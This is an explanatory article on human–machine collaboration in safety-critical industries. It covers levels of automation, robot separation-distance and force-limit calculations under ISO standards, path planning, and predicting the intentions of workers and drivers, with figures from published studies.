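# Human–machine collaboration in safety-critical industries: how machines assist people and people assist machines

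## The two directions of assistance and the industries that use them

Human–machine collaboration is work in which people and intelligent machines depend on each other. Factories, cars, aircraft, ships, nuclear plants and railways all have some form of it. Machines help people by monitoring, predicting, advising or steering, and people help machines by labeling data, demonstrating tasks, stepping in or supervising.

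A robot cell for aircraft manufacturing is an example of a machine helping a person. Two depth sensors and a thermal camera cover the space around a robot arm. A neural network locates the worker in the combined image, and a controller slows the arm according to the risk of a collision. The worker carries on with the job without giving commands. The controller estimates the risk from the speeds involved, how fast the gap between worker and arm is changing, and the temperature of the surface nearest the arm, which helps distinguish a person from a toolbox.

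People can also help machines, such as when a worker tells a robot which object to pick up but the software cannot identify it from the words alone. In one experiment, the worker wore an eye-tracking headset, and the software used where the worker was looking to choose among the possible objects. It found the right object in 65% of test cases, compared with 26% without the gaze data.

*Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries*, a 2024 literature review by Ramos, Gianini, Leva and colleagues, sorts the field by whether machines assist people or people assist machines. It calls the field collaborative intelligence, defined as an arrangement in which a person and a machine depend on each other and interact to reach a goal. An inspector and a scanner that check the same weld separately, with nobody comparing the results, would not qualify. Akata and colleagues proposed a stricter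 definition in 2020, called hybrid intelligence, which requires the pair to achieve something neither could achieve alone. Much of the work in the review would have trouble meeting that requirement.

*Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) defines an industry as safety-critical if a failure there may kill people, cause serious injury, seriously damage the environment, or harm plant or property. Its examples include construction, healthcare, energy, aviation, space and transport.

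### Forms of help

Ramos and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a machine assists a person. It can monitor the person and the task, detect critical conditions and adapt its support to the person's state of mind. It can amplify physical abilities, as exoskeletons and remotely operated robots do. It can also act as a cobot, a robot designed to share a workspace with people, and take on complementary tasks or stand in for the worker when needed.

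People also assist machines, though this work is less visible from the shop floor. They annotate data, for example by marking which images contain a pedestrian. Because this is slow and expensive, engineers often use active learning, in which the model selects the examples a person should label. People also demonstrate tasks for a machine to imitate, or intervene when it is about to do something wrong. Experts validate and explain a machine's behaviour, since even software that generates explanations of its own output needs someone to check them.

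Accidents are part of the case for keeping people involved. Ramos and colleagues cite the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 as an example of poor integration between crew and automation, and they list lost expertise, reduced vigilance and information overload among the causes of such failures. The first two are part of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person who mostly watches automation loses awareness and skill.

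### Levels of automation

A machine's level of automation is how much of a task it takes over. *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (National Academies, 2020) describes this as the balance between human and computer control of a given task. The best-known scale is named after Sheridan and Verplank, whose *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms.

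The scale has ten steps. At the bottom, the person does everything. Further up, the computer offers a set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. In the middle, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and one step higher, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. Above that, it acts first and reports afterwards, and at the top, it decides and acts without involving the person.

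A single number does not show which part of the task the computer has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four stages and let the level differ at each:

| Stage | What happens | Example on a ship's bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Sensing and collecting data | Radar picks up other vessels |
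| Information analysis | Interpreting the data | Software projects their courses and flags a collision risk |
| Decision selection | Choosing what to do | An advisory system proposes a turn |
| Action implementation | Doing it | The autopilot moves the rudder |

A ship might automate the first two stages almost completely and leave the turn to the officer. Unlike Fitts's list, an older table of what people and machines each do better, this approach allows for degrees of automation. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do rather than simply taking work away from them.

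Errors at different stages have different consequences. According to *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), automation of the first two stages can improve on unaided human performance even when it is only about 70% reliable. Automated decisions and actions depend more on how well the person judges when to trust them, because the person has to follow a proposal or reject it. Someone can still weigh a doubtful radar contact against the view from the window, but has less room to do this with a recommended turn.

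Some systems change their level of automation during work. The system in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) estimates the mental workload of an operator handling vehicles. At workload level 4, it automates only information gathering, so that the operator stays aware of the situation. At level 5, the operator is overwhelmed and dropping many tasks, so the system also analyses, decides and acts.

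Experiments show that more automation at a given stage does not always improve results. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, performance fell significantly when person and system generated options jointly, compared with either doing so alone. Automating the choice among options lowered workload and raised awareness, but improved performance only slightly. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the human factors researcher Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match what happens in real operations. The four stages are still useful for describing what a system does, but they are much less reliable for predicting how a control-room crew will perform with it.

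### Models, policies and error rates

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds examples into the function, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. In supervised learning, people often supply the right answers, so a machine that assists a driver may depend on human annotators. A classifier is a model whose output is a category, such as "drowsy" or "alert". It usually computes a score and compares it with a threshold that engineers can change.

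A policy is the rule by which a machine chooses an action in each situation. Reinforcement learning is a way of acquiring a policy by trial and error from rewards and penalties. Many versions of it estimate a quantity written Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect from taking action *a* in situation *s* and choosing well afterwards. After each action the program moves its estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

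where *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the situation that followed, the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The policy is then to take the action with the highest Q. When there are too many situations to list in a table, a neural network estimates Q instead, and the method becomes deep reinforcement learning.

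Designers have to include everything they care about in the reward. In one study in the review by Ramos and colleagues, engineers added a penalty for collisions, and the robot learned in simulation to change its path when a person came too close. Training in simulation keeps the robot's mistakes off the factory floor. For the same reason, Ramos and colleagues recommend training in a digital twin, a virtual copy of a machine and its surroundings that exchanges data with the original. But the copy can fail to keep up with changes in the original. One obstacle-avoidance system in their review used a twin that supplied positions and distances but still lacked a method for registering moving obstacles.

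Researchers most often report a classifier's accuracy, the share of all its answers that are correct, but this number is close to useless for rare events. Suppose that a monitor checks a driver 10,000 times and the driver is drowsy in 100 of those checks. A monitor that never sounds an alarm is 99% accurate and misses every dangerous moment. A monitor that detects 90 of the 100 but also sounds on 5% of the remaining 9,900 checks gives 495 false alarms. It is only about 95% accurate, although it is plainly the better safety device. However, only 90 of its 585 alarms are real, fewer than one in six, and a driver may soon start to ignore them.

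The miss rate is the share of real events that the system fails to report (10% for the second monitor), and the false-alarm rate is the share of uneventful moments in which it raises an alarm (5%). Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In one of the articles that Bach and colleagues reviewed, users of a diagnostic aid preferred false alarms to misses because they thought a missed finding would do much more harm.

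In the robot cell from the opening, the detector produced 2.4% false positives when it combined depth and thermal data, compared with 36.87% for depth alone and 64.35% for temperature alone. Fewer false detections mean fewer unnecessary stops, which helps production. The false positive rate doesn't measure how often the detector misses a person, which affects the risk of the arm hitting someone.

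### What the research literature covers

Ramos and colleagues searched five scientific databases for work published between 2006 and 2023, restricted to higher-ranked journals and conferences and to industrial or safety-critical uses. They ended up with 91 articles, the oldest from 2014 and most from 2019 or later. Their tables divide as follows:

| Direction | Task | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Machine assists person | Predicting intentions and recognising motion | 25 |
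| | Planning cobot movements and scheduling tasks | 13 |
| | Assessing safety | 11 |
| | Recognising a person's state | 10 |
| | Controlling robots | 6 |
| | Detecting and tracking people or objects | 4 |
| | Predicting accidents and errors | 4 |
| | Optimising designs | 2 |
| | Estimating a person's mental model of the system | 2 |
| Person assists machine | During learning | 13 |
| | During deployment | 3 |

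Two articles appear twice in the upper part, so the 93 entries come to 75 articles on machines assisting people and 16 on people assisting machines. (The review's text mentions two works on deployment, but the table has three.)

Manufacturing dominates, and many articles name no industry. In the application column of the same tables, 17 articles concern cars, 5 concern aviation, and 2 each concern nuclear power, shipping and rail. One article counts under both aviation and nuclear power, and the aviation count excludes factories that build aircraft. Among the 16 articles on people assisting machines, 3 concern cars, 1 concerns deep-sea submersibles, and none concerns aviation, nuclear power or rail.

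These counts show fairly well where researchers who publish under such headings have put their effort, but they are a poor guide to practice. Labelling data is a routine part of building supervised models, yet hardly anyone publishes it as "collaborative intelligence", so the ratio of 75 to 16 almost certainly understates how much machines rely on people. Ramos and colleagues also say that they analysed only a sample of the relevant literature.

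Which direction a study belongs to is also partly a matter of judgement. A study that uses brain signals to predict a worker's next movement counts as a machine assisting a person, while one that uses them to detect that the worker has sensed an emergency counts as a person assisting a machine. Both use similar equipment, and the worker doesn't deliberately help in either case.

A count also doesn't show whether any of the systems work outside the laboratory. Only a minority of the articles included tests in several real-world settings, and Ramos and colleagues complain that authors typically use a task to show off a technique without validating it for the intended users and conditions.

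Bach and colleagues started with 640 articles and kept the 24 in which intended users interacted with a concrete AI system in a safety-critical industry. Seventeen of these concern healthcare, and no other industry has more than three, so the review offers little evidence about cockpits or control rooms in particular. The groups of users were also small, ranging from 4 to 129 people with an average of about 27.

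Of the 24 studies, 16 used only subjective measures, such as questionnaires about trust or perceived workload, 7 combined these with objective measures, such as completion time or heart rate, and 1 used only an objective measure, eye movement. Subjective and objective measures do not always agree. Operators of a drone swarm found physical controls more mentally demanding than digital ones, but their heart-rate variability showed no increase in load. In a study from outside the 24, people performed worse with the decision aids that they trusted and preferred most.

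Bach and colleagues also rated each system on the nine-level technology readiness scale, where 9 means proven in actual operation, because none of the articles gave a rating. No system reached 9, four reached 8, and sixteen were at 3 (experimental proof of concept) or 4 (validated in a laboratory). So one review largely covers algorithms that had good test scores but few realistic trials, while the other largely covers trials with real users who mostly reported how the system felt to use. Few studies in either review directly measured whether a person and a machine together made fewer dangerous mistakes than either would have made alone.

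## Robots that work beside people

Factories traditionally keep industrial robots behind fences because a fast, heavy arm can kill anyone in its way. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, describes four ways to protect people who work inside the fence. The robot can stop whenever a person enters its space. A worker can guide the arm by hand. The controller can slow the arm as a person approaches and stop it before contact, which engineers call speed and separation monitoring. Finally, the controller can allow contact but limit how hard the arm hits or squeezes, which is called power and force limiting.

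Engineers often set one constant speed, slow enough for the worst collision possible at that workplace. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that this lengthens every work cycle, even when nobody is near the robot. Buying a robot designed for collaboration doesn't necessarily help. According to *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario*, such robots cost 50% to over 100% more than ordinary ones, move more slowly and repeat their movements less precisely. That paper recommends keeping the ordinary robot and adding sensors.

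### Finding the person

Laser scanners, camera systems and pressure-sensitive floors for this purpose are already on the market. Most detect that something is close but do not identify it, so a passing delivery vehicle slows the robot just as a person would. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, looked for ways to distinguish people from vehicles. Weight alone was a poor guide because their estimates of the load on each foot of a worker (25 to 60 kg) and each wheel of a vehicle (50 to 200 kg) overlap. A thermal camera worked better and detected people up to 4 metres away, although clothing, helmets and masks weaken the signal.

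The aircraft-manufacturing cell with two depth sensors and a thermal camera detects people by both shape and heat. *A Multimodal Approach to Human Safety in Collaborative Robotic Workcells* (2021) describes the cell as intended for assembling fuselage panels, with contact allowed only while the robot is standing still. The software first removes the static background and groups the remaining points into clusters. It then writes depth and temperature into separate colour channels of one image and passes it to YOLOv3, an object-detection network that the engineers retrained on such images. The network draws a box around each person it finds.

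A mannequin can look like a worker in depth data alone, and a warm robot arm can look like one in temperature data alone, which helps explain why combining the two gave many fewer false positives than using either by itself. The controller then applies five fuzzy rules, which can treat a situation as partly "medium risk" and partly "high risk", so the arm's speed changes gradually instead of jumping whenever someone crosses a line on the floor. The team tested the system in a laboratory and then in a full-scale cell.

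### How much distance a robot needs

The protective separation distance is the gap at which a robot can still stop before it reaches an approaching person. ISO/TS 15066 calculates it by adding six lengths:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes, S_r is the distance the robot covers before it reacts, and S_s is the distance it covers while braking. C, the intrusion distance, is how far a hand or another part of the body can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position, and Z_r is the possible error in the robot's. Z_r is typically only 0.1 mm, according to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*, so nearly all the measurement error comes from Z_d.

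Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s. The system needs 0.1 seconds to react and the robot needs 0.3 seconds to stop. If the robot brakes evenly, its average speed while stopping is half its initial speed. The three margins total 0.2 metres. The second column shows the same robot at half the speed, which stops in 0.15 seconds with the same braking force.

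| Part of the distance | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person, during reaction and braking | 0.64 m | 0.40 m |
| Robot, before it reacts | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Robot, while braking | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| Margins | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Total** | **1.09 m** | **0.69 m** |

Slowing the robot down shortens the distance by 40 centimetres, 24 of them because the person has less time to walk before the robot stops. The person's movement, which the robot can't control, makes up the largest part of the distance in both columns. The distance also rules out some sensors. The capacitive skin on the arm of Bosch's APAS system detects obstacles at 2 to 5 centimetres, far too late for the robot in the example.

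A controller usually needs the answer the other way round: given the current gap, how fast may the arm move towards the person? Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the rule in a form equivalent to

v = √(h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − h

where *h* is the person's speed, *a* is the braking rate, *T* is the reaction time, *d* is the gap and *C* now stands for all the margins together. In the example, this gives 1.0 m/s at 1.09 metres and 0.5 m/s at 0.69 metres. At 0.36 metres it gives zero, so the arm has to stop.

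The result depends heavily on the speed that engineers assume for the person. The usual constant is 1.6 m/s, a walking speed from an older standard, ISO 13855, which doesn't cover people who run, jump or fall. ISO/TS 15066 also allows a system to use measured speeds. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed only 0.8 m/s because its laboratory workspace was small, with a robot moving at up to 0.3 m/s. These values give a distance of about 0.35 metres if the arm brakes evenly. At 1.6 m/s the same robot would need about 0.53 metres, so assuming the lower speed shortens the distance by about a third.

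The formula also can't make up for a detector that misses a person altogether, because no term covers that case. Z_d allows only for small errors in where the camera places someone.

The formula became part of a full international standard with ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second part of ISO 10218. This part covers complete robot cells, and its Annex L deals with the separation distance. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The 2011 edition listed the four methods of collaboration without explaining how to implement them. The new one takes over the formulas of ISO/TS 15066 and makes them normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply them.

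### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting needs much less space, because the arm may touch a person while it is moving. The speed limit comes from a model that treats the body part as a spring. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives the model's inputs as the highest permitted contact force *F* for that part of the body, its stiffness *k*, and the effective masses of the robot and the body part, m_r and m_h, meaning how much of each one's mass takes part in the collision.

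Pressing the spring until it pushes back with force *F* takes an energy of F²/2k. The collision supplies ½μv², where *v* is the speed at which the two approach each other and μ is the combined mass m_r·m_h/(m_r + m_h). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest safe speed:

v = F / √(μk)

In an invented example, the force limit is 100 newtons, the stiffness is 20,000 newtons per metre, and the effective mass is 6 kg for the robot and 3 kg for the body part. The reduced mass is then 2 kg, and the speed limit is 0.5 m/s. Halving the permitted force would lower the speed limit to 0.25 m/s.

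The force and pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 cover 29 regions of the body and are based on pain thresholds. The specification distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot arm knocks a hand aside and the hand can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the arm pins the hand against a table. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the new edition of ISO 10218 keeps these limits but moves them to an informative annex, which formally makes them guidance. They are still hard to ignore, because the main text refers to them and requires force and pressure measurements. The main text also requires a specific assessment of contact with the face or head.

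Designers can reduce the risk with rounded edges, larger contact surfaces and soft coverings. None of this helps much if the robot is holding a knife. The new edition therefore drops the term "collaborative robot" and treats collaboration as a property of the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program. (The word cobot remains common in research and marketing.)

Hartmann and colleagues expect the measurements to make new installations slower and more expensive, which may discourage companies from using cobots where they don't need them. Simulation could reduce the number of physical tests by helping to find the points where contact would be worst. For tasks that require higher speeds, they think distance monitoring or ordinary separation will often remain the better choice.

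### Avoiding unnecessary stops

The standard distance rule is cautious because it assumes that the person walks straight at the robot at a constant speed and that the two are closest once the robot has stopped. Parma and colleagues tested this rule with settings that allowed no movement towards a person within about half a metre. They compared it with two controllers that also use the person's acceleration. Both controllers calculate the smallest gap that would occur during an emergency stop, 500 times a second.

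In a 15,000-second simulation, a robot under the standard rule completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task. With one of two new controllers it completed 994, but the arm strayed far from the planned path to get around the person. In a real factory, the arm might then hit a fixture or confuse the worker. The second controller can slow the arm along its path and limits how far it may stray. Its average path error was 63% lower than the first controller's in simulation and about half the first controller's on a real arm.

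The large difference in laps probably depends on how much time the simulated person spent near the robot. All the controllers used the same recording of human movement, so the person never reacted to what the robot did. A real worker who sees an arm swerve may step back, freeze, or reach in to catch a part. The controllers allow for sudden changes in movement only through a fixed margin of 0.25 metres.

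Other methods have produced smaller gains. Himmelsbach and colleagues describe work by Scalera and colleagues, who drew safety zones around the robot's links and the worker's body and changed the zones' size with the speed of both. This shortened a sorting task by 10%. Lucci and colleagues combined distance monitoring with force limits, so the arm can keep moving close to a person and has to stop completely only on contact.

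Grushko and colleagues gave workers gloves that vibrate when a hand is in the robot's planned path. In user studies, people finished their tasks more efficiently with the gloves. The warning lets workers help avoid a collision too, by moving out of the way, but it shouldn't replace an automatic stop, since people can overlook or ignore it.

### Planning a path around a person

When slowing down would waste too much time, the robot can look for another route. An arm with six joints has far too many positions for a program to check them all, so many planners use a rapidly exploring random tree. The program starts the tree with the arm's current position and picks another position at random. It finds the nearest position already in the tree, takes a short step from there towards the random one, and keeps the step if the arm wouldn't hit anything. It repeats this until a branch reaches the goal.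 Random choices tend to extend the tree into unexplored areas, although the first path the program finds is rarely the shortest.

*Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries* describes several ways for robots' path planners to account for people. An early planner marked the spaces a worker was likely to occupy and calculated the probability of a collision for each path. Later planners used cameras or forecasts of human motion to update the path during work. Another accounted for whether the worker could see the robot and take a tool from it in a comfortable position.

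Artificial potential fields guide a robot arm without searching for a path. The goal exerts an imaginary pull on the arm, obstacles push it away, and the arm follows the sum of these forces. The method is fast enough to react to a moving person, but the forces can cancel out and leave the arm stuck before it reaches the goal.

Neural networks can also propose paths quickly, but it is hard to prove that every path they propose is safe. One planner in the review therefore uses a simplex architecture, in which the network plans the path while conditions allow and a deterministic algorithm takes over when they don't. Engineers can then focus their safety analysis on the fallback and the rule for switching, which are much easier to check than the network. The switch must still happen early enough for the fallback to find a safe path or stop the arm.

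A robot can follow a safe path and still alarm the person next to it. In another reviewed article, researchers trained a model to estimate how far a robot's plan differs from what people expect, and the planner then searched for plans that differ less. The resulting route can be longer, but a worker who can guess where the arm is going is less likely to step in its way.

### Dividing the work

Robots and workers often have to take turns, so a program may also assign and schedule their tasks. The most common method in the review is timeline-based planning. Each participant has a timeline of activities, with rules about their order and limits on how long each may take. The planner partly controls the robot's timeline but not the worker's, so its plan must still work if the worker is slow.

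A worker might take 20 to 40 seconds to fit a bracket. If the robot must not bring the next panel until the bracket is in place, the planner can give it another job for the first 40 seconds or have it wait for a signal. The robot's timing is also uncertain, because the robot may have to slow down or change its path when someone comes near.

Cameras can reduce uncertainty about when a worker will finish a task by tracking the worker's progress. One system compares the worker's movements with recordings of earlier performances of the same task, stretching or compressing the recordings to match the worker's pace. In three realistic assembly operations, it estimated the remaining time more accurately than a method based only on elapsed time. It did not yet detect mistakes, so a worker who had fitted the wrong part could still appear to be on schedule.

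Such scheduling can take control away from workers. *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries* cites research that links autonomy at work to well-being and recommends assistance systems that don't make all the decisions. But a good scheduler can also reduce mental demands, because the worker no longer has to keep track of everything the robot needs.

The review also mentions systems that would detect bias in a worker's decisions and choose the most effective way to persuade them. This could prevent some bad decisions, but it adds to the worry about autonomy, because a worker has little real choice if the software selects whichever argument is most likely to change their mind. A better compromise is to let the scheduler suggest an order for the tasks and let the worker change it. Timeline planners are well suited to this because they already treat the worker's actions as outside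 their control.

### Lifting aids and exoskeletons

Some robots carry part of a load while the worker steers it. They usually rely on impedance control, which makes the arm yield like a spring and damper when someone pushes it. One controller in the review measures the force between worker and robot, how quickly that force is changing, and the speed of the arm's tip. Fuzzy rules turn these measurements into levels of assistance, and a neural network selects the level that keeps the worker's effort low and the movement smooth. Too much assistance can make the load hard to steer.

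An exoskeleton is a frame that a person wears to support their movements. In one design study, engineers used Bayesian optimisation to choose the spring stiffness of an ankle exoskeleton. This method statistically estimates how well each design would perform and how uncertain that estimate is. It then picks the next design to try, because it looks good or because little is known about designs like it, and updates the estimates with the result. The method is useful when each trial is slow or expensive.

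In a computer simulation, the best design reduced the energy that the body uses to walk by 24.91% compared with walking without assistance. The engineers used a model of the muscles, the skeleton and their connection to the device, with data on forces and movements. The study shows that the method can find a promising spring, but it doesn't show that a worker would use a quarter less energy over a shift. It also concerns walking, which puts different demands on the body from lifting parts or holding a drill overhead.

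### Rules for machines that learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) sets health and safety requirements for machinery, including robots that work with people. *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries* explains that companies must consider these requirements during design and throughout the life of the system. It names three concerns: machines whose behaviour keeps changing, machines that interact closely with people, and AI that serves as a safety component. A shared robot cell can involve all three. If a network locates the worker and the controller relies on its output to stop the arm, an error in the network is a failure of a safety function.

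Engineers commonly follow ISO 12100, a general standard for machinery, to reduce such risks. They must first remove hazards through design, for example by making the robot's arm lighter or lowering its top speed. They must then add safeguards against the hazards that remain, such as a camera that triggers a stop, and finally inform users about any risk that is left. This order favours measures that still work when the software makes an error.

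ISO 10218 sets minimum reliability levels for individual safety functions. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition also requires an assessment of cyber threats, because an intruder who can reprogram a robot or switch off its safety functions can cause physical harm. The part of the standard for robot manufacturers excludes nuclear facilities and explosive atmospheres, so engineers in some of the most dangerous workplaces can't rely on it alone.

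It is difficult to show that a neural network meets a given reliability level, because its error rate depends on the conditions in which it is used. A detector that works in one hall may do worse in another where the clothing, lighting or heat sources are different. Parma and colleagues, whose controllers calculate the safe speed with explicit equations, note that sensor makers have started to offer certified systems for tracking people in real time. Engineers can check the equations directly and concentrate their testing on whether the sensors detect the person.

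## Predicting what a person will do next

The separation rules for robots assume that a person may walk straight at the arm from their current position. If the controller had a good estimate of where the person was going, it could often let the arm keep working. Intention prediction means estimating a person's goal or next action before they carry it out. The software has to make this estimate from only the start of a movement, such as two steps across the floor or a glance in a mirror. Waiting for more of the movement improves the estimate but leaves less time to use it.

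*Brain4Cars* (Jain, Koppula and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes predicting an action from activity recognition, in which the software labels an action after recording all of it. Recognition is usually easier, so a high score for recognising movements is weak evidence of how well a system can predict them.

*Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries* has 25 entries on predicting intentions and recognising motion. Of these, 11 concern manufacturing, 5 concern cars, 2 concern air traffic control, and 7 name no specific industry. None of the 25 concerns ships, nuclear plants or railways.

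### Inferring a goal from a path

A common method assumes that people take fairly efficient routes. For each possible goal, the program adds the distance the person has already walked to the shortest remaining distance, then subtracts the shortest distance from the starting point. The result is the extra distance the person would have walked if that were the goal. The probability of goal *g* is then

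P(g | path) ∝ P(g) · exp(−β · extra distance)

P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the person starts moving. The number β sets how strongly the program counts a detour against a goal. Because ∝ means "proportional to", the program then scales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose a worker has walked 2 metres. A parts rack is 3.1 metres away and was 5 metres from the starting point, so the extra distance is 0.1 metres. A tool bench is 4.6 metres away and was 6 metres from the starting point, so its extra distance is 0.6 metres. If both goals were equally likely at first, the rack's probability is 88% when β is 4 per metre and 62% when β is 1. The prior matters more when β is low. If the worker normally goes to the bench three times as often as to the rack, the rack's probability falls to 71% with β at 4 and to 35% with β at 1.

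In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), the robot repeats a similar calculation each time it observes the person's position, using the previous result as the new prior. It scores each movement separately, and a movement toward a goal makes that goal more likely.

Both versions can go wrong when people plan badly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) tested them on a puzzle in which an agent collects keys to reach a gem. When the agent took an inefficient route to its goal, scoring the whole route gave that goal a very low probability. Scoring single movements did especially badly when the agent turned back for a second key, because it treated the walk back as a series of random steps. A worker who returns for a forgotten tool could cause the same error. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly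 Rational Agents* (2021) therefore models mistaken goals, plans and actions separately.

The formula also always divides all the probability among the goals on its list. If the extra distances in the example were 3.1 and 3.6 metres, the worker would clearly be going somewhere else, perhaps to the exit. The rack would still get 88%, because the formula uses only the difference between the two distances.

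### Lowering confidence when the forecast fails

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) address this problem by estimating β while the person moves. They treat β as a measure of how well the robot's model currently explains what the person is doing, whereas researchers traditionally treat it as a measure of how rational the person is. Under the traditional interpretation, someone who sensibly walks around a puddle would seem irrational if the robot's model didn't include the puddle.

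The program keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β. In a simplified version with two values, 1 and 4, both start at 50%. The person can step straight towards the goal or take a detour that adds 0.5 metres. The probability of a detour is 12% if β is 4 and 38% if β is 1. After one detour, the probability that β is 4 falls to 24%, and after a second it falls to 9%. The program then spreads its forecast over a wider area, and the robot keeps further away. The program gradually gives old observations less weight, so confidence can recover when the person becomes predictable again.

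Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation with a small quadcopter. In a third of the walks, the person went straight to a goal known to the robot. In another third, they walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map. In the rest, they visited two known goals and then returned to the start, which was not a known goal. The team compared their method with two robots, one with β fixed at 10 and the other with β fixed at 0.05.

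All three robots performed about equally well when people went straight to the goal. When there was a spill, the adaptive robot, which updated β, almost always kept a safe distance and also arrived sooner than the others. The robot with permanently low confidence came closer to people than the adaptive one, so its vague forecasts did not make it safer. When people returned to the unlisted goal, the robots kept similar distances from them, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

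The recordings involved only one person at a time, who couldn't react to the quadcopter. The method also estimates the collision risk of a whole flight as the risk at its most dangerous moment, which it limits to 1%. If ten moments each carried an independent 1% risk, the total risk would be 9.6%. It would be 1% only if the same movement by the person led to a collision at all ten moments. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic and rely on the robot to keep replanning as the person moves.

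### Hidden Markov models and recurrent networks

Engineers often use a hidden Markov model for signals such as a driver's glances, which are harder to compare by distance than paths across a floor. The model has a set of hidden states, such as "stay in lane" and "change lane", with probabilities of moving from one state to another and of seeing each observation in each state.

In each interval, the program updates its estimate of the driver's plan in two steps, first allowing for a change of mind and then accounting for the new observation. Suppose the probability that the driver plans to change lane is 10%. In each interval, a driver who plans to stay has a 5% chance of deciding to change lane, and one who plans to change has a 90% chance of still wanting to. The first step raises the probability to 13.5%. The driver then checks the left mirror, which happens in 60% of intervals before a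 lane change and 10% of other intervals. The second step raises the probability to 48%. If the driver checks the mirror again in the next interval, repeating both steps raises it to 84%.

Jain and colleagues train a separate model for each manoeuvre and choose the one that best fits the last few seconds of data. In their extended version of the model, the road and the car's speed influence the driver's hidden state, which influences the driver's head movements. Each head movement also depends on the one before, since heads turn smoothly.

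A recurrent neural network replaces the named states with a list of numbers, h, that it updates at every moment:

h_t = f(W·x_t + H·h_(t−1) + b)

Here x_t is the new sensor data, h_(t−1) is the list from the moment before, and the network learns W, H and b during training. The function *f* keeps the numbers within a limited range. A final layer turns h_t into a probability for each manoeuvre. Simple recurrent networks learn poorly from events many steps back, because the training signal fades as it passes back through the steps. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks reduce this problem with a separate memory cell and three gates, which control how much new information enters the cell, how much old information it discards, and how much it passes on.

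Jain and colleagues also had to train their LSTM network to predict manoeuvres early. They trained it to predict correctly at every moment beforehand, but penalised errors exponentially more as the manoeuvre approached. An error in the first second, when the driver may not have looked anywhere yet, therefore adds little to the total penalty.

Many newer sequence models are transformers, which compare all moments in a recording directly instead of passing everything through one running memory. This makes it easier to connect a mirror check with something that happened several seconds earlier. But large models usually need many examples of people changing lanes, and using a transformer doesn't provide more of them.

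### Drivers

To collect such examples, Jain and colleagues put cameras, GPS and a speed recorder in the cars of ten drivers and asked them to drive as usual. The recordings cover 1,180 miles over two months. The team marked 274 lane changes, 131 turns and 295 stretches of straight driving. Every 0.8 seconds, the software used the last five seconds of data to calculate the probabilities and announced a manoeuvre if its probability passed a threshold.

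In the results, precision is the share of announcements that were correct, and recall is the share of actual manoeuvres that the software correctly announced.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without a model of time | 43.7% | 37.7% | 1.20 s |
| Hidden Markov model | 67.8% | 67.7% | 3.72 s |
| Extended hidden Markov model | 77.4% | 71.2% | 3.53 s |
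| LSTM network | 84.5% | 77.1% | 3.58 s |
| LSTM network with better head tracking | 90.5% | 87.4% | 3.16 s |

Improved head tracking raised precision by 6 percentage points and recall by 10, so part of the progress came from better measurements. The abstract combines the best accuracy with a warning time of 3.5 seconds, but the version with that accuracy gave 3.16 seconds. *Predicting Driver Intention Using Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that another network reached 94.1% accuracy on the same data, 3.75 seconds ahead.

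These scores would probably be lower on an ordinary drive. More than half of the marked events were manoeuvres, but most real driving is straight ahead. False announcements could therefore outnumber correct ones, as they did for the drowsiness monitor. Jain and colleagues found that distraction was the main cause of false predictions. When a driver turned to a passenger or looked at the scenery, the software sometimes treated this as checking the traffic.

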